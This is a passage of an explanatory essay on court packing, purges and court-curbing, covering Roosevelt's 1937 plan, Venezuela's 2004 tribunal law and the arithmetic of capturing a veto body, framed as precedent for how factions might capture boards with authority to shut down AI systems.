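# Court packing and judicial purges as precedents for capturing AI shutdown authority

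## What a veto body is and what it means to capture one

Court packing means changing who sits on a court in order to change how it decides. The phrase dates from the 1930s, when President Franklin Roosevelt tried to enlarge a United States Supreme Court that kept striking down laws he wanted. Governments elsewhere have since added judges, forced them out, replaced them or left their seats empty. The same problem can arise wherever a few people have the power to stop what others want to do. A small board that can halt an AI system faces this risk, because the people it could stop may try to choose its members.

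A veto body is a group whose refusal or order can stop an action that others want to take, such as a court that can block a government. A shutdown board is a veto body for AI. It is a committee, board or agency with shutdown authority, which is the recognised power to halt, withhold or require changes to an AI system. For example, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can halt the release of a model even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit it, under an agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). A veto body is captured when the people it exists to check gain lasting control of its decisions. Most of the evidence about capture comes from courts, because political leaders have interfered with their membership for centuries, while shutdown boards are only a few years old.

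### Why governments want to control courts

Judicial review makes a court a veto body. In *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing*, the law professor Versteeg (2026) defines it as the power to decline to enforce a law that the court finds unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court asserted this power in *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803, and Austria created the first specialised constitutional court in 1920. By 2011, more than 80% of the world's constitutions provided for some form of judicial review, according to Sobreira (2026) in *How Courts Die*. Courts with this power don't always have the final say. Canada's parliament can override its Supreme Court, and many legislatures undo rulings by amending the constitution. Versteeg still regards such courts as independent, provided they can constrain politicians when it matters without retaliation.

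Judges can use the power against a government only if the government cannot dismiss them for it. Security of tenure is meant to prevent such dismissals by protecting members from removal before their terms end, except for proven misconduct. US Supreme Court justices serve for life. In most countries, judges of ordinary courts serve for life or until a retirement age, while members of constitutional courts usually have limited terms. Hans Kelsen, the jurist who designed the specialised constitutional court, wanted limited terms and political selection because he saw a court that annuls statutes as a "negative legislature" that should not drift too far from the elected one.

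The length of judges' terms determines how long a government must wait to appoint a majority of a court. On a court of nine with staggered nine-year terms, one seat falls vacant each year, so a government that controls appointments will fill a majority of the seats in five years without breaking any rule. It may not fill any seats in that time if the judges serve for life.

Some governments refuse to wait for a court's membership to change. They can ignore its rulings, but open defiance reduces a regime's legitimacy. They can also put pressure on the sitting judges, remove subjects from the court's jurisdiction, or speed up the change in membership. Unlike defiance, speeding up the change gives the government a court whose rulings still count. Sobreira lists what a government can get from such a court: approval for laws of doubtful constitutionality, constitutional changes that it could not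 push through the political process, help in staying in power, and obstruction of its successors if it loses power. Even settled autocracies often keep their high courts, partly to appear lawful.

The more a court decides, the more there is to gain by capturing it. *The Global Assault on the Judiciary* (Haggard and Tiede, 2024), which uses data from 98 countries over 31 years, found that attacks on courts have increased as courts have come to decide more of the critical political disputes. The growing reach of courts is probably not the whole explanation, since the study also found attacks more likely where legislatures and oversight agencies were already weak and where populists held office.

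Courts are also badly placed to defend themselves. They can rule that an attack on their membership is unlawful, but as Versteeg points out, such a ruling works only if the politicians it constrains obey it. Courts have no police or budget of their own to enforce it.

### What counts as court packing

American writers have mostly used "court packing" to mean adding seats. *Comparative court-packing* (2023), by the Czech legal scholars Kosař and Šipulová, draws on cases from around the world to propose a wider meaning. It defines court packing as a change in the make-up of an existing court that is irregular, is actively driven, and either creates a new majority there or restricts the old one.

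The first is that the number or identity of the judges changes. The second, irregularity, does the most to distinguish court packing from ordinary changes in membership. An irregular change departs from the rules in force when the members took office, and Kosař and Šipulová count settled conventions among those rules as well as written law. When Justice Anthony Kennedy left the US Supreme Court in 2018, President Donald Trump replaced him with Brett Kavanaugh and gained a decisive vote. That was not court packing, because the Constitution gives the president the power to nominate justices and Kennedy had left voluntarily. The appointment of Amy Coney Barrett, shortly before the 2020 election, is harder to classify. It was irregular only if a convention existed against confirming a justice in a presidential election year without support from both parties, and Americans disagree about whether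 one did. Kosař and Šipulová accept that such grey areas exist, and they are presumably wider for a young committee, which has had little time to form conventions.

Third, someone involved in choosing the judges must drive the change. A run of deaths that gives a president several seats to fill does not qualify. Fourth, the change must affect a court that already exists. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's proposal for a new system of administrative courts in Hungary may have served a similar purpose, but Kosař and Šipulová class it as a different practice.

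The last element of the definition is the effect on the court's majority, and narrowing an opposing majority is enough. Suppose a government has five sympathisers on a court of thirteen and adds two seats, which it fills with two more. It now has seven of fifteen, still a minority, but its opponents' margin has shrunk from three votes to one, so Kosař and Šipulová count this as packing. They do not ask whether the new judges later prove loyal, and a law with another genuine purpose still qualifies if it produces a new majority as a side effect.

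They do exclude reforms that take effect only after their sponsors have probably left office. The European Union's General Court grew from 28 judges to 54 over several years, but they argue that this was not packing because nobody designed the reform to create a majority. That reasoning is somewhat inconsistent with their claim that intentions do not matter. A better reason for the exclusion is that a slow expansion spreads the appointments over several governments, so no single government gains control.

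Sobreira rejects the broad definition and uses "court packing" only for adding seats, treating the removal of judges as a separate method. The choice of label matters little, but the broad definition is more useful for comparing tactics, because a government blocked from using one can try another. "Packing by adding seats" is a clearer phrase for the narrow sense.

### Expanding, emptying and swapping

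Kosař and Šipulová sort the cases into three strategies and find that the most common is expanding the court, which means adding seats so that new members can outvote the old majority. This may be because expansion leaves every sitting judge in place and so looks compatible with the rule of law. It is also easy to excuse. When Arizona enlarged its supreme court from five justices to seven in 2016, and Georgia went from seven to nine the same year, the sponsors in both states cited a growing caseload. Neither state's constitution fixed an exact number of justices, so an ordinary law was enough.

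Emptying reduces the number of sitting judges. A legislature can do this openly by abolishing seats, as happened repeatedly in Argentina. Its Supreme Court shrank to five judges in 1950, grew to seven in 1958, returned to five in 1966, grew to nine under President Carlos Menem in 1990 and shrank to five again in 2006. Nearly all the reductions Kosař and Šipulová found were responses to an earlier expansion. Leaving vacancies unfilled is less conspicuous. The Czech president Václav Klaus declined to nominate candidates for the Constitutional Court between 2003 and 2005, which severely restricted its work, although Kosař and Šipulová note that not everyone would call this packing.

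Swapping means replacing sitting judges without changing the size of the court. The techniques range from impeachment on a pretext to generous pay-offs for judges who agree to leave. Lowering the retirement age can remove many judges at once and looks neutral. Bangladesh cut the age from 65 to 62 in 1977 with immediate effect, and several justices lost their posts. A purge is any removal of sitting members before their terms would have ended. It is part of a swap if the government then fills the seats, and it empties the court if the government leaves them vacant.

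One tactic fits none of the three because it prevents a change of membership. Leisure and Kosař named it court-hoarding, which means that politicians improperly extend the terms of judges loyal to them. Sobreira's example is Hungary, where parliament abolished the retirement age for constitutional judges once most of them were loyal to Orbán. In 2015, Brazil's Congress raised the retirement age for judges from 70 to 75 to deny further appointments to President Dilma Rousseff, whose party would otherwise have chosen ten of the eleven judges on the highest court. Sobreira does not count this as hoarding, because the judges who stayed on owed Congress no loyalty.

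Scholars call these measures court-curbing, a term that also covers weakening a court without changing its membership. In North Carolina, legislators halved the chief justice's administrative budget while the state had a surplus. Other governments have removed subjects from a court's jurisdiction, raised its quorum (the number of members who must take part for a decision to count) or replaced its president. A court without money or jurisdiction can no longer block the government, but unlike a captured court, it cannot help the government either. Politicians often combine the two kinds of measure. Haggard and Tiede describe a Mexican reform of September 2024 that cut the number of Supreme Court judges, raised the number of votes needed to declare a law unconstitutional and replaced the appointment of judges with popular elections.

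### How many seats a faction needs

Swapping opponents for loyal members generally takes fewer changes than adding loyal members or removing opponents. Suppose a body has *n* sitting members, all of whom vote, and decides by simple majority. If *f* members are loyal to the faction that wants control and the rest oppose it, the faction trails by *n* − 2*f* votes. Each addition or removal closes the gap by one vote, while each swap closes it by two. The faction therefore needs more than *n* − 2*f* additions or removals to win, but only more than *n*/2 − *f* swaps.

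With nine members of whom three are loyal, the gap is three votes:

| Tactic | Changes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding loyal members | 4 | 7 of 13 |
| Removing opponents | 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Swapping opponents for loyal members | 2 | 5 of 9 |

A faction can also combine tactics. It wins whenever additions plus removals plus twice the number of swaps exceeds *n* − 2*f*. In the same body of nine, one swap and two additions would give it six votes out of eleven.

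Swapping members thus takes the fewest appointments, but it is often not the easiest tactic politically, because it means removing particular people who have security of tenure. Adding seats takes more appointments but leaves everyone's tenure intact. The number of appointments needed also depends on how many existing members are already sympathetic. Menem added four seats to a court of five, so even after filling them all he needed one sympathiser among the original members to have a majority of five out of nine.

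Existing vacancies help too, because *n* counts only sitting members. After President Boris Yeltsin suspended Russia's Constitutional Court in 1993, a new constitution raised its size from fifteen judges to nineteen. Two of the original fifteen seats were already empty, so Yeltsin had six appointments to make. Six loyal appointees would have needed four allies among the thirteen existing judges for a majority. If the court had been full, four loyal appointees would have needed six allies among fifteen.

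These figures change if the body needs more than a simple majority to act, or if a failure to decide favours one side. They also hold only if appointees vote as the faction hopes, and judges with secure tenure do not always do so.

A faction does not always need a majority of the whole body. Many high courts assign cases to smaller chambers, and Kosař and Šipulová observe that controlling the right one can be enough, such as the chamber that hears election disputes or the one that disciplines judges. If a court of thirty sends every election case to a chamber of five, three loyal judges in that chamber would decide all of those cases. If the court's president assigns judges to chambers, a faction with three allies anywhere on the court may need to win over only the president, who could then move those allies into the chamber.

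## Roosevelt's 1937 plan and the effect of a threat to add seats

In February 1937, President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to let him add up to six justices to the nine-member Supreme Court. The Senate killed the bill that July. By then the Court had begun to uphold the kinds of laws it had been striking down, and historians still disagree about whether the threat of new seats caused the change.

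### The rulings and the formula

The New Deal, the programme Roosevelt began in 1933 to end the Depression, gave the federal government new powers over industry, farming and labour. The Supreme Court began striking down parts of it in January 1935, starting with a section of the National Industrial Recovery Act on oil shipments. In May it struck down a pension scheme for railway workers and the Recovery Act's binding codes on wages and prices. In 1936 it rejected a law that paid farmers to plant less and another that regulated coal mining. That June, in *Morehead v. New York ex rel. Tipaldo*, it ruled by five votes to four against New York's minimum wage for women, which seemed to mean that the states could not set wages either.

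The Senate Judiciary Committee found in *Reorganization of the Federal Judiciary* (1937) that the Court had invalidated only 11 of the 2,699 statutes Roosevelt signed in his first term. But those 11 included his main industrial recovery laws.

A few votes could change the outcome in many of these cases. *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?* (Ho and Quinn, 2010) describes a bloc of four conservatives (Van Devanter, McReynolds, Sutherland and Butler), a bloc of three liberals (Brandeis, Stone and Cardozo) and two justices in between, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes and Owen Roberts. Roosevelt won re-election by a landslide in November 1936, but in four years he had not had a seat on the Court to fill. The justices' average age was 71, the highest in the Court's history to that point, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society.

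Under the bill, whenever a federal judge had reached 70, had served at least ten years and did not leave within six months, the president would appoint an additional judge to the same court. The draft that Roosevelt attached to his *Message to Congress on the Reorganization of the Judicial Branch* (1937) capped the Supreme Court at fifteen members and the number of new judges in all federal courts at fifty. Six justices were over 70: the four conservatives, Hughes and Brandeis. The ten years could be served "continuously or otherwise", which allowed the formula to cover Hughes, who had served from 1910 to 1916 and returned to the Court only in 1930.

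With three liberals already on the bench, six loyal appointees would have given Roosevelt nine votes out of fifteen, enough to win without Hughes or Roberts. They would not have reversed every defeat, because the Court had ruled unanimously against the Recovery Act's codes, and the nine sitting justices could still have outvoted six new ones.

An old justice could prevent the extra appointment by retiring, but Roosevelt would then fill the empty seat. Replacing a conservative would help Roosevelt more than adding a seat. Attorney General Homer Cummings told the committee that if the Court thinks six more members would harm it, "it can avoid that result by resigning."

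### The efficiency argument

Roosevelt presented the bill as a way to speed up the courts. He told Congress that the Supreme Court had declined to hear 717 of the 867 petitions it received in the previous year, which he took as a sign that it was overburdened. He added that older judges tended to stop inquiring into new conditions, so the courts needed a constant supply of "younger blood". Cummings supplied figures showing more than 50,000 pending cases in the lower courts. In March, the Department of Justice (1937) defended the plan on four grounds and listed the "reckless use of injunctions" against federal laws first, although the bill contained nothing about injunctions.

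The formula did not fit the bill's stated purpose of adding capacity. The committee pointed out that the number of new judges would depend on how many old ones refused to retire, not on how many cases were waiting. Of the 24 lower-court judges aged 70 or more, only ten sat in the 84 district courts, where trials took place. A president could appoint a man of 69 years and 11 months, who could then serve for ten years before the bill applied to him. If a judge over 70 did retire, the court would be no larger than before. That clause makes more sense in a bill meant to change who decides cases than in one meant to add capacity.

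On 9 March Roosevelt changed his argument in a radio address, which the committee later reprinted. He accused the Court's majority of acting as a policy-making body and called for action to "save the Constitution from the Court and the Court from itself". He denied wanting "spineless puppets" on the bench, but said that if packing meant appointing justices who would not override Congress on policy, he favored it. This argument was closer to his real reason and easier to defend, but it also confirmed that his first one had been a cover.

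Hughes then answered the first reason with the Court's own records. On 22 March, Burton Wheeler, a Democratic senator from Montana who was leading the opposition, read the committee a letter from Hughes. Hughes wrote that the Court was "fully abreast of its work" and had just heard cases it had agreed to take only four weeks earlier. He said that about 60% of the petitions for review were wholly without merit, and another 20% or so had some plausibility but failed on examination. The remainder was roughly the share the Court accepted, so Hughes and Roosevelt largely agreed on the numbers but disagreed about whether refusing to hear a case was a sign of overload. Hughes argued that more justices would slow the Court down because there would be "more judges to hear, more judges to confer, more judges to discuss". He declined to comment on the policy behind the bill.

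Hughes said he had time to consult only two colleagues, Van Devanter and Brandeis, and that both approved the letter. Brandeis was 80 and the oldest of the liberals, so his support made it hard to present the resistance as a conservative cause. The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper of Roosevelt's old university, concluded that the letter left the administration "in a woefully weak position".

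The claim about the lower courts was better supported. Later that year, *Time* reported that a conference of senior judges had found 17 courts behind with their work, down from 34 the year before, and had asked for 16 more judges. Judges have an interest in reporting a backlog, but the finding suggests that the backlog was real and justified about a third of the 50 appointments in the bill.

### The defeat in the Senate

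Democrats held 76 of the 96 Senate seats when Roosevelt announced the bill on 5 February, but he had consulted almost none of them. At his *Press Conference* (1937) that day, he asked reporters to hold the news in strict confidence until a clerk had begun reading the message to Congress. The chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, Hatton Sumners, opposed the bill from the start, so the administration took it to the Senate first.

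The Court's behaviour soon weakened the case for the plan. On 29 March, in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, five justices upheld a minimum wage for women in Washington State. The Court had rejected a similar New York law ten months earlier, with Roberts, now one of the five, voting against it. On 12 April the same five upheld the National Labor Relations Act (the Wagner Act), which protected trade unions. On 18 May Van Devanter announced that he would retire. Congress had made retirement easier in March by guaranteeing retired justices their full salary, a measure Roosevelt had endorsed in his message.

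The Judiciary Committee voted ten to eight against the bill on the day of Van Devanter's announcement. Seven of the ten were Democrats. In its report of 14 June, the committee urged the Senate to reject the measure "so emphatically" that nobody would ever propose its like again. It objected to the bill whether or not the Court had ruled correctly, because a later government could use the same method to lengthen working hours or take away farm relief. Roosevelt had pointed out that Congress had often changed the Court's size before. The committee reviewed all seven changes and concluded that, after John Adams's presidency, Congress had acted for administrative reasons in every case but one. In 1866, it had shrunk the Court to stop President Andrew Johnson from making appointments.

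Joseph Robinson of Arkansas, the Democratic leader in the Senate, brought a milder version to the floor in early July. It raised the age from 70 to 75 and allowed no more than one extra justice per calendar year. Even so, with Van Devanter's seat to fill, one extra justice in 1937 and another in January 1938, Roosevelt could have had six sympathetic votes out of eleven within seven months. Robinson seems to have had promises from a narrow majority, partly because senators liked him and expected him to get Van Devanter's seat. He died of a heart attack on 14 July, and several senators considered themselves free of their promises. On 22 July the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, which ended the attempt to enlarge the Supreme Court.

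Congress did pass a smaller law, which Roosevelt approved in late August with his *Memorandum Approving a Bill for Judicial Reform* (1937). The law gave the government the right to take part in cases about the constitutionality of federal laws and a quicker route of appeal. Roosevelt had asked for both in February but had left them out of his bill. Neither proposal had ever faced much resistance. *The Judicial Reforms of 1937* (2020) records that the Senate approved a resolution on injunctions twelve days after his message.

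### Why a large majority was not enough

Roosevelt's majority had formed around the New Deal, and many of its members did not think supporting his laws obliged them to support his Court plan. Blake (2019), in *"Justice Under the Constitution, Not Over It"*, similarly found that most Americans disliked the Court's rulings against the New Deal but also opposed packing as the remedy. A month after the announcement, 47% favored the plan and 53% opposed it, according to Gallup's *A Supreme Court Power Play*, and opinion stayed close for months. A Democratic senator could therefore vote against the president without much fear of losing his seat.

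Republicans, with only 16 Senate seats, mostly kept quiet and let Democrats lead the attack, so Roosevelt could not turn the vote into a test of party loyalty. A bare majority was also not enough, because Senate rules let opponents keep debating until two-thirds of those voting agreed to stop them. By July the opponents were organised to filibuster.

Delay then helped the opponents, because the Court could issue rulings while the Senate was still debating the bill. Caldeira (1987), in *Public Opinion and the U.S. Supreme Court*, studied 18 Gallup polls taken between 3 February and 10 June 1937 and found that the justices' own conduct, together with press coverage, had a crucial influence on how the public saw the Court. Each ruling for the government gave wavering senators a reason to think the bill unnecessary. But these rulings cannot have been the only reason for the bill's defeat, since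 Ho and Quinn note that resistance in Congress and among the public was already fierce before the Court announced its decision in *Parrish*.

### Did the threat change the Court's decisions?

A popular account, known as "the switch in time that saved nine", holds that the threat worked even though the bill failed. The switch was the change in Roberts's vote. The account is correct only if Roberts had been voting against laws of this kind, he began voting for them, the threat of new seats caused the change, and the change saved the Court from enlargement.

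Roberts had been voting mostly with the conservatives. In the term that began in October 1935, he agreed with all four of them in 68% of the non-unanimous cases and with all three liberals in 18%. But in 1934 he had written the opinion in *Nebbia v. New York*, which let a state fix the price of milk.

Ho and Quinn tested whether Roberts really changed. They collected 2,813 votes in 334 divided cases from the 1931 to 1940 terms and placed each justice on a single scale according to who voted with whom. Justices who often agree sit close together, and cases with unusual alliances count for little. The method doesn't require deciding in advance which side of a case is liberal. On this measure, Roberts moved sharply to the left in the 1936 term, and the estimated probability that he did not is close to zero. The raw figures also show the shift. He agreed with all three liberals in 73% of that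 term's divided cases and with all four conservatives in 18%, nearly the reverse of the year before.

Roberts said that the law had required different votes. In a memorandum that Justice Felix Frankfurter published in 1955, after Roberts's death, Roberts explained that New York had only asked the Court to treat its minimum wage as different from one the Court had struck down in 1923. He saw no difference, and he did not think it right to overrule the 1923 case without being asked. This accounts for two votes, but it is hard to reconcile with the opinion he joined without comment in the New York case, which condemned minimum wages for women in sweeping terms. It also cannot explain a shift across a whole term's cases.

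The dates are a problem for the claim that the bill caused the shift. The justices voted privately in *Parrish* on 19 December 1936, and Roosevelt announced his plan 48 days later, on 5 February 1937. Roberts had already voted to uphold the law. The December vote was four to four only because Stone was ill, and everyone expected him to supply the fifth vote when he returned. He came back a few days before the announcement. The justices then held the decision until 29 March to avoid appearing to give in to Roosevelt, but the delay made it look like a response to him. Because Roosevelt had kept his plan secret before announcing it, the plan cannot explain Roberts's vote in *Parrish*.

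A looser version of the claim is still possible, in which Roberts foresaw an attack of some kind without knowing what it would be. Members of Congress had been proposing ways to curb the Court before 1937, and the November 1936 election had shown how strong Roosevelt was. Ho and Quinn reran their analysis to find out when Roberts's voting shifted, placing the break at each of 61 cases over three years. The best fit was early in the 1936 term, soon after the election and before the Court issued *Parrish*. They conclude that the timing fits the election as a cause better than the bill. They do not say that it proves either, since voting records cannot show a motive.

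The bill could more plausibly have influenced the cases that followed *Parrish*, because the justices knew what Roosevelt was proposing when they decided them. The Court heard the Wagner Act cases on 10 and 11 February, within a week of the announcement, and decided them by five to four in April. It upheld the main parts of the Social Security Act in May. However, the justices would also have known that the proposal was in trouble, at least by the time they voted on Social Security.

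The legal historian Barry Cushman makes the most sustained case against political explanations in *Rethinking the New Deal Court* (1998). He doubts that the justices had much to fear from a bill that met such strong opposition. Scholars who share his approach point instead to gradual change in legal doctrine, with *Nebbia* as an early step, and to better-drafted statutes and better government lawyers. Tushnet, in *The Hughes Court*, likewise finds that the law changed a good deal between 1930 and 1941 but without a sudden revolution in 1937.

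Ho and Quinn's results fit poorly with the gradual account. Stanley Reed, a much stronger advocate than his predecessor, took over the government's Supreme Court cases in March 1935, yet Roberts did not shift left in the cases Reed argued before the 1936 term. It is also hard to see why Roberts drifted back to the right within a few years if the government had simply learned how to win his vote. That drift is less certain than the original shift, because so many of the justices he could be compared with had left by then. The main weakness in Ho and Quinn's evidence is the small sample, with only 21 divided cases between *Parrish* and the end of the 1936 term. An unusual run of cases that happened to suit Roberts's existing views could produce some of the same pattern.

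Cushman describes the remaining dispute as one about which factors mattered and how much each constrained the justices. Roberts probably did change, and rather suddenly. The election is a more likely political cause than the bill, though the bill may have helped hold the new majority together through the spring.

Roberts's change of position surely helped save the Court from enlargement, since the bill lost its urgency once Roosevelt was winning cases. Yet Roosevelt kept pressing for it after *Parrish*, the Wagner Act ruling and Van Devanter's retirement. He had reason to, since a majority of one that depended on Roberts could disappear with the next case. He was also expected to give the first vacancy to Robinson, whose loyalty to the New Deal on the bench was far from certain.

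### Influence without a change of membership

Roosevelt soon got a secure majority by waiting. Hugo Black replaced Van Devanter in August 1937, and Reed replaced Sutherland in January 1938. With Brandeis, Stone and Cardozo, that made five votes without either Hughes or Roberts, so Roberts's vote was decisive for less than a year. Getting the same majority by adding seats would have taken four new justices. By the end of 1941 Roosevelt had named seven of the nine justices, all through deaths and retirements. The other two were Roberts and Stone, whom Roosevelt had promoted to chief justice. Roosevelt filled these vacancies under the existing rules, so this was not court packing as Kosař and Šipulová define it. Ho and Quinn attribute the Court's long-term transformation overwhelmingly to Roosevelt's appointees. By 1940 these justices had moved the Court so far that Roberts was its most conservative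 member, whether or not his own views had changed.

Any influence the threat had was thus much weaker than capture. It could have affected particular decisions in the spring of 1937, but it gave Roosevelt no control over later ones, because a justice who yields to pressure can change his mind again when the pressure stops. Capture would have meant appointing justices who already shared the government's views and so needed no pressure.

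A threat to add seats can nonetheless succeed by changing few votes. Roosevelt needed four new justices to outvote the conservatives and both justices in the middle, but he needed only one existing justice to switch sides to win the cases he was losing five to four. A closely divided veto body is therefore much more vulnerable to a threat than a united one. Pressure on Roberts could not plausibly have saved the Recovery Act's codes, which all nine justices had rejected.

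Security of tenure gives judges little protection against added seats. Under Roosevelt's plan, each justice would have kept his seat, but his vote could have fallen from one-ninth of the Court to one-fifteenth. Congress could have made this change with an ordinary law because the Constitution does not fix the number of justices. If it had fixed the number at nine, Roosevelt would have had to threaten a constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, and the justices could more easily have ignored him.

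It is also hard to establish afterwards that a threat has worked. Kosař and Šipulová treat the switch as a typical example of pressure on sitting judges, with more confidence than the historical record supports. An added seat or a dismissal is public, so opponents can challenge it, but a member who yields to a threat gives the same kind of legal reasons as one who has been persuaded. Historians have the date of the private vote in *Parrish*, Roberts's memorandum and the justices' docket books, which Cushman (2017), in *Inside the 'Constitutional Revolution' of 1937*, used to reconstruct their discussions of the minimum wage, labour and Social Security cases. They still have not settled why Roberts voted as he did.

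## Adding seats: Venezuela in 2004 and Hungary after 2010

Roosevelt never filled an added seat, but supporters of President Hugo Chávez filled twelve in Venezuela in one day in December 2004, and Viktor Orbán's governing alliance filled four in Hungary in 2011. Both courts later did much less to obstruct the governments that had enlarged them. Chávez's coalition had only a slim majority in the legislature and had to get around rules requiring a two-thirds vote, while Orbán's alliance had the two-thirds it needed to change the rules lawfully.

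### Venezuela's divided tribunal

Chávez took office in 1999 with wide support for cleaning up the judiciary. Human Rights Watch's *The Courts* cites a 1998 survey in which only 0.8% of Venezuelans had confidence in the judiciary. A new constitution that December created a Supreme Tribunal of Justice with 20 members. Each would serve a single 12-year term, and the National Assembly could remove them only by a two-thirds vote. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers about Venezuela's Court-Packing Law* (2004) notes that assemblies with pro-Chávez majorities chose all 20 of the first justices by votes of at least two-thirds.

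Four years later, many of those justices were ruling against him. Venezuelan lawyers generally believed the tribunal was evenly split by early 2004. But it decided most cases in six chambers, so the balance within each chamber mattered more than the overall balance. Chávez's opponents had a majority in the chamber for election disputes. His allies had a majority in the constitutional chamber, which reliably voted three to two for the government in major cases, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Crafting a Chavista Court* (2009).

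Two rulings provoked the government most. In August 2002 a narrow majority of the tribunal found too little evidence to open a criminal case against four generals accused of joining the coup that had briefly removed Chávez that April. In March 2004 the tribunal's electoral chamber ruled that a referendum on recalling Chávez should go ahead. The National Electoral Council had rejected 876,017 of the 2,708,510 signatures on the opposition's petition, which left it short of the number required, but the chamber ruled that the signatures were valid. A week later the constitutional chamber overruled it, and the opposition had to start collecting signatures again.

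### The law of May 2004

Chávez signed a new law on the tribunal in May 2004, a day after the National Assembly passed it. The *Ley Orgánica del Tribunal Supremo de Justicia* (2004) added two seats to every chamber, giving the constitutional chamber seven members and the other five chambers five each, for a total of 32.

The constitution required a two-thirds vote to change organic laws, which govern how state institutions are set up and run, but the coalition passed this one by simple majority, as Human Rights Watch's *Separation of Powers Under Assault* describes. Its members also changed the substance of the law after the Assembly had voted on it, and merged articles to avoid debating each one. The Venezuelan jurist Brewer-Carías, a critic of the law, complained in *Principales innovaciones en la Ley Orgánica del Tribunal Supremo de Justicia* (2005) of enormous articles with up to thirty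 unnumbered paragraphs.

The law also required a nominee for justice to win two-thirds of the Assembly at the first three sessions, but only a simple majority at the fourth. Brewer-Carías compared this to company shareholder meetings, where the threshold falls if an earlier meeting fails to reach it. A coalition with a bare majority could propose its own candidates, lose three votes and win the fourth, so it had no reason to look for candidates the opposition could accept. The law required at least three working days' notice of a session, so if the coalition moved quickly, the opposition could delay an appointment for only about two weeks. Venezuela's National Assembly (2022) kept the fourth-session rule when it revised the law.

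Venezuelan jurists disagreed about whether the constitution allowed justices to be appointed by simple majority. But all twenty sitting justices had received a two-thirds vote, and most of the jurists Human Rights Watch consulted agreed that this was the general practice. Breaking with that convention could make the appointments irregular even if they were constitutional.

Candidates reached the Assembly through a nominating committee, which was supposed to keep politicians from picking their friends. Brewer-Carías argued that the constitution allowed only representatives of different parts of society to sit on it. The new law gave five of the committee's eleven seats to members of the Assembly and let a simple majority of the Assembly choose all eleven. The same coalition therefore controlled both who could be a candidate and who was chosen. The law also made it easier to remove sitting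 justices.

### Why every chamber gained two seats

The electoral chamber had three members, two of whom were identified with the opposition. The law added two seats, which could turn the government's minority of one to two into a majority of three to two. One new seat would have given it a tie at best.

The table assumes that all twelve new members sided with the government and that no sitting member left.

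| Body | Government side before | Government side after |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral chamber | 1 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Constitutional chamber | 3 of 5 | 5 of 7 |
| Whole tribunal | 10 of 20 | 22 of 32 |

One extra justice would have been enough to win a vote of the whole tribunal. Adding twelve makes sense only if the aim was to control the chambers, and Kosař and Šipulová observe that the new seats secured Chávez a majority in every one. The electoral chamber handled the fewest cases, so a law that enlarged it alone would have been hard to justify publicly. Human Rights Watch suggested that this may be why the coalition insisted on enlarging all six chambers.

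The Assembly did not fill the new seats until December, after Chávez had won the recall referendum in August, so they came too late to affect the dispute that had prompted so much of the anger. In March, his existing majority in the constitutional chamber had protected him, along with that chamber's claim that it could overrule the others. By July, the electoral chamber's two opposition members had also left under threat of suspension. The added seats helped the government in later disputes, which it would no longer have to fight chamber by chamber.

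### How the government defended the law

Some of the law's supporters said the justices had too much work, but four serving justices and one former justice told Human Rights Watch that only two or three of the six chambers had trouble keeping up. The only reason that Iván Rincón Urdaneta, the tribunal's president and reputedly an ally of Chávez, could offer for enlarging the other chambers was that new members would help with administrative tasks, which staff could have done. As with Roosevelt's bill, the number of new judges did not match the backlog of cases.

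Officials had a stronger argument that opposition judges were deciding cases by their politics. Several of them made it in Human Rights Watch's *Rigging the Rule of Law* (2004), citing the ruling on the coup. Human Rights Watch opposed the law, but it called that ruling highly questionable and accepted that some judges might have let their convictions interfere. However, the government's allies on the constitutional chamber voted just as predictably. Letting one side choose twelve more justices could change which side the tribunal favoured without making it less partisan.

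Another defence was that the coalition was only "un-packing" a court that earlier governments had packed. This was weak, because only two of the twenty justices had sat on the old Supreme Court before Chávez became president, and his supporters had chosen all twenty for the new tribunal. Brewer-Carías accepted that Venezuela needed a new law because the 1999 constitution had changed the tribunal's structure, but that change did not require twelve extra seats.

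### The appointments of December 2004

The coalition filled the twelve new seats and five vacancies in December by simple majority. According to Human Rights Watch, it didn't show the opposition the names until the vote. Just before the names became public, the pro-government legislator Pedro Carreño said that among the candidates "there is no one who will act against us". The seventeen new justices were a majority of the 32-member court, so the coalition no longer depended on any of the older members.

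On the same day the Assembly appointed 32 substitutes, who sit when a justice is on leave or has to withdraw from a case. Substitutes had replaced two pro-Chávez justices who had to withdraw before the 2002 ruling on the generals, and a substitute was among the three who signed the electoral chamber's ruling of March 2004. With control of the reserve list, the government would not lose its majority in the same way again.

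One of the new justices was Luis Velázquez Alvaray, who had been a main sponsor of the law as a legislator. The tribunal appoints and dismisses Venezuela's lower-court judges through a six-member commission, so capturing it had also given the coalition influence over all the other courts. His new colleagues made Velázquez Alvaray the commission's president, and some 400 lower-court judges lost their posts under him.

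### The tribunal's record from 2005 to 2013

Antonio Canova and three other Venezuelan lawyers studied what the tribunal did next, counting 45,474 decisions by the three chambers that review the acts of public authorities. Un Estado de Derecho, the association that published their study, gave the main results in its *Informe alternativo al cuarto informe periódico de la República Bolivariana de Venezuela* (2015). Most of the decisions are weak evidence of whether the tribunal was independent, because they settled procedural points or disputes in which the government had no stake.

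Smaller groups of cases provide more useful evidence. Only 9% of the constitutional chamber's 20,798 decisions dealt directly with the legality of public authorities' actions. The chamber upheld 7% of those challenges, at least in part, and dismissed 77% without ruling on their substance. In the political-administrative chamber, which hears claims against government bodies, about 10% of 1,197 actions to annul an official decision succeeded at least in part. That chamber granted 17 of 966 requests from private parties for urgent orders against public bodies, compared with 99 of 100 requests from public bodies for such orders against private parties.

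Rulings against official bodies sometimes favoured the government. The electoral chamber decided 50 disputes about elections to public office, and the challenger won twelve. Nine of those twelve rulings favoured one political camp over the other, and in eight of the nine the winner was on the government's side.

Canova and his colleagues found no ruling that annulled a law on a subject the government had declared strategic, or a law that had expanded the government's powers. Caracas Chronicles' *Red justice in numbers* (2014) summed up the study as showing that the tribunal had never ruled against the government, but the study's own figures do not support that. The constitutional chamber annulled parts of several national laws and upheld challenges to two presidential decrees, one on ports and one on the state's legal office, although the association's conclusions say that it never questioned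 the president's acts.

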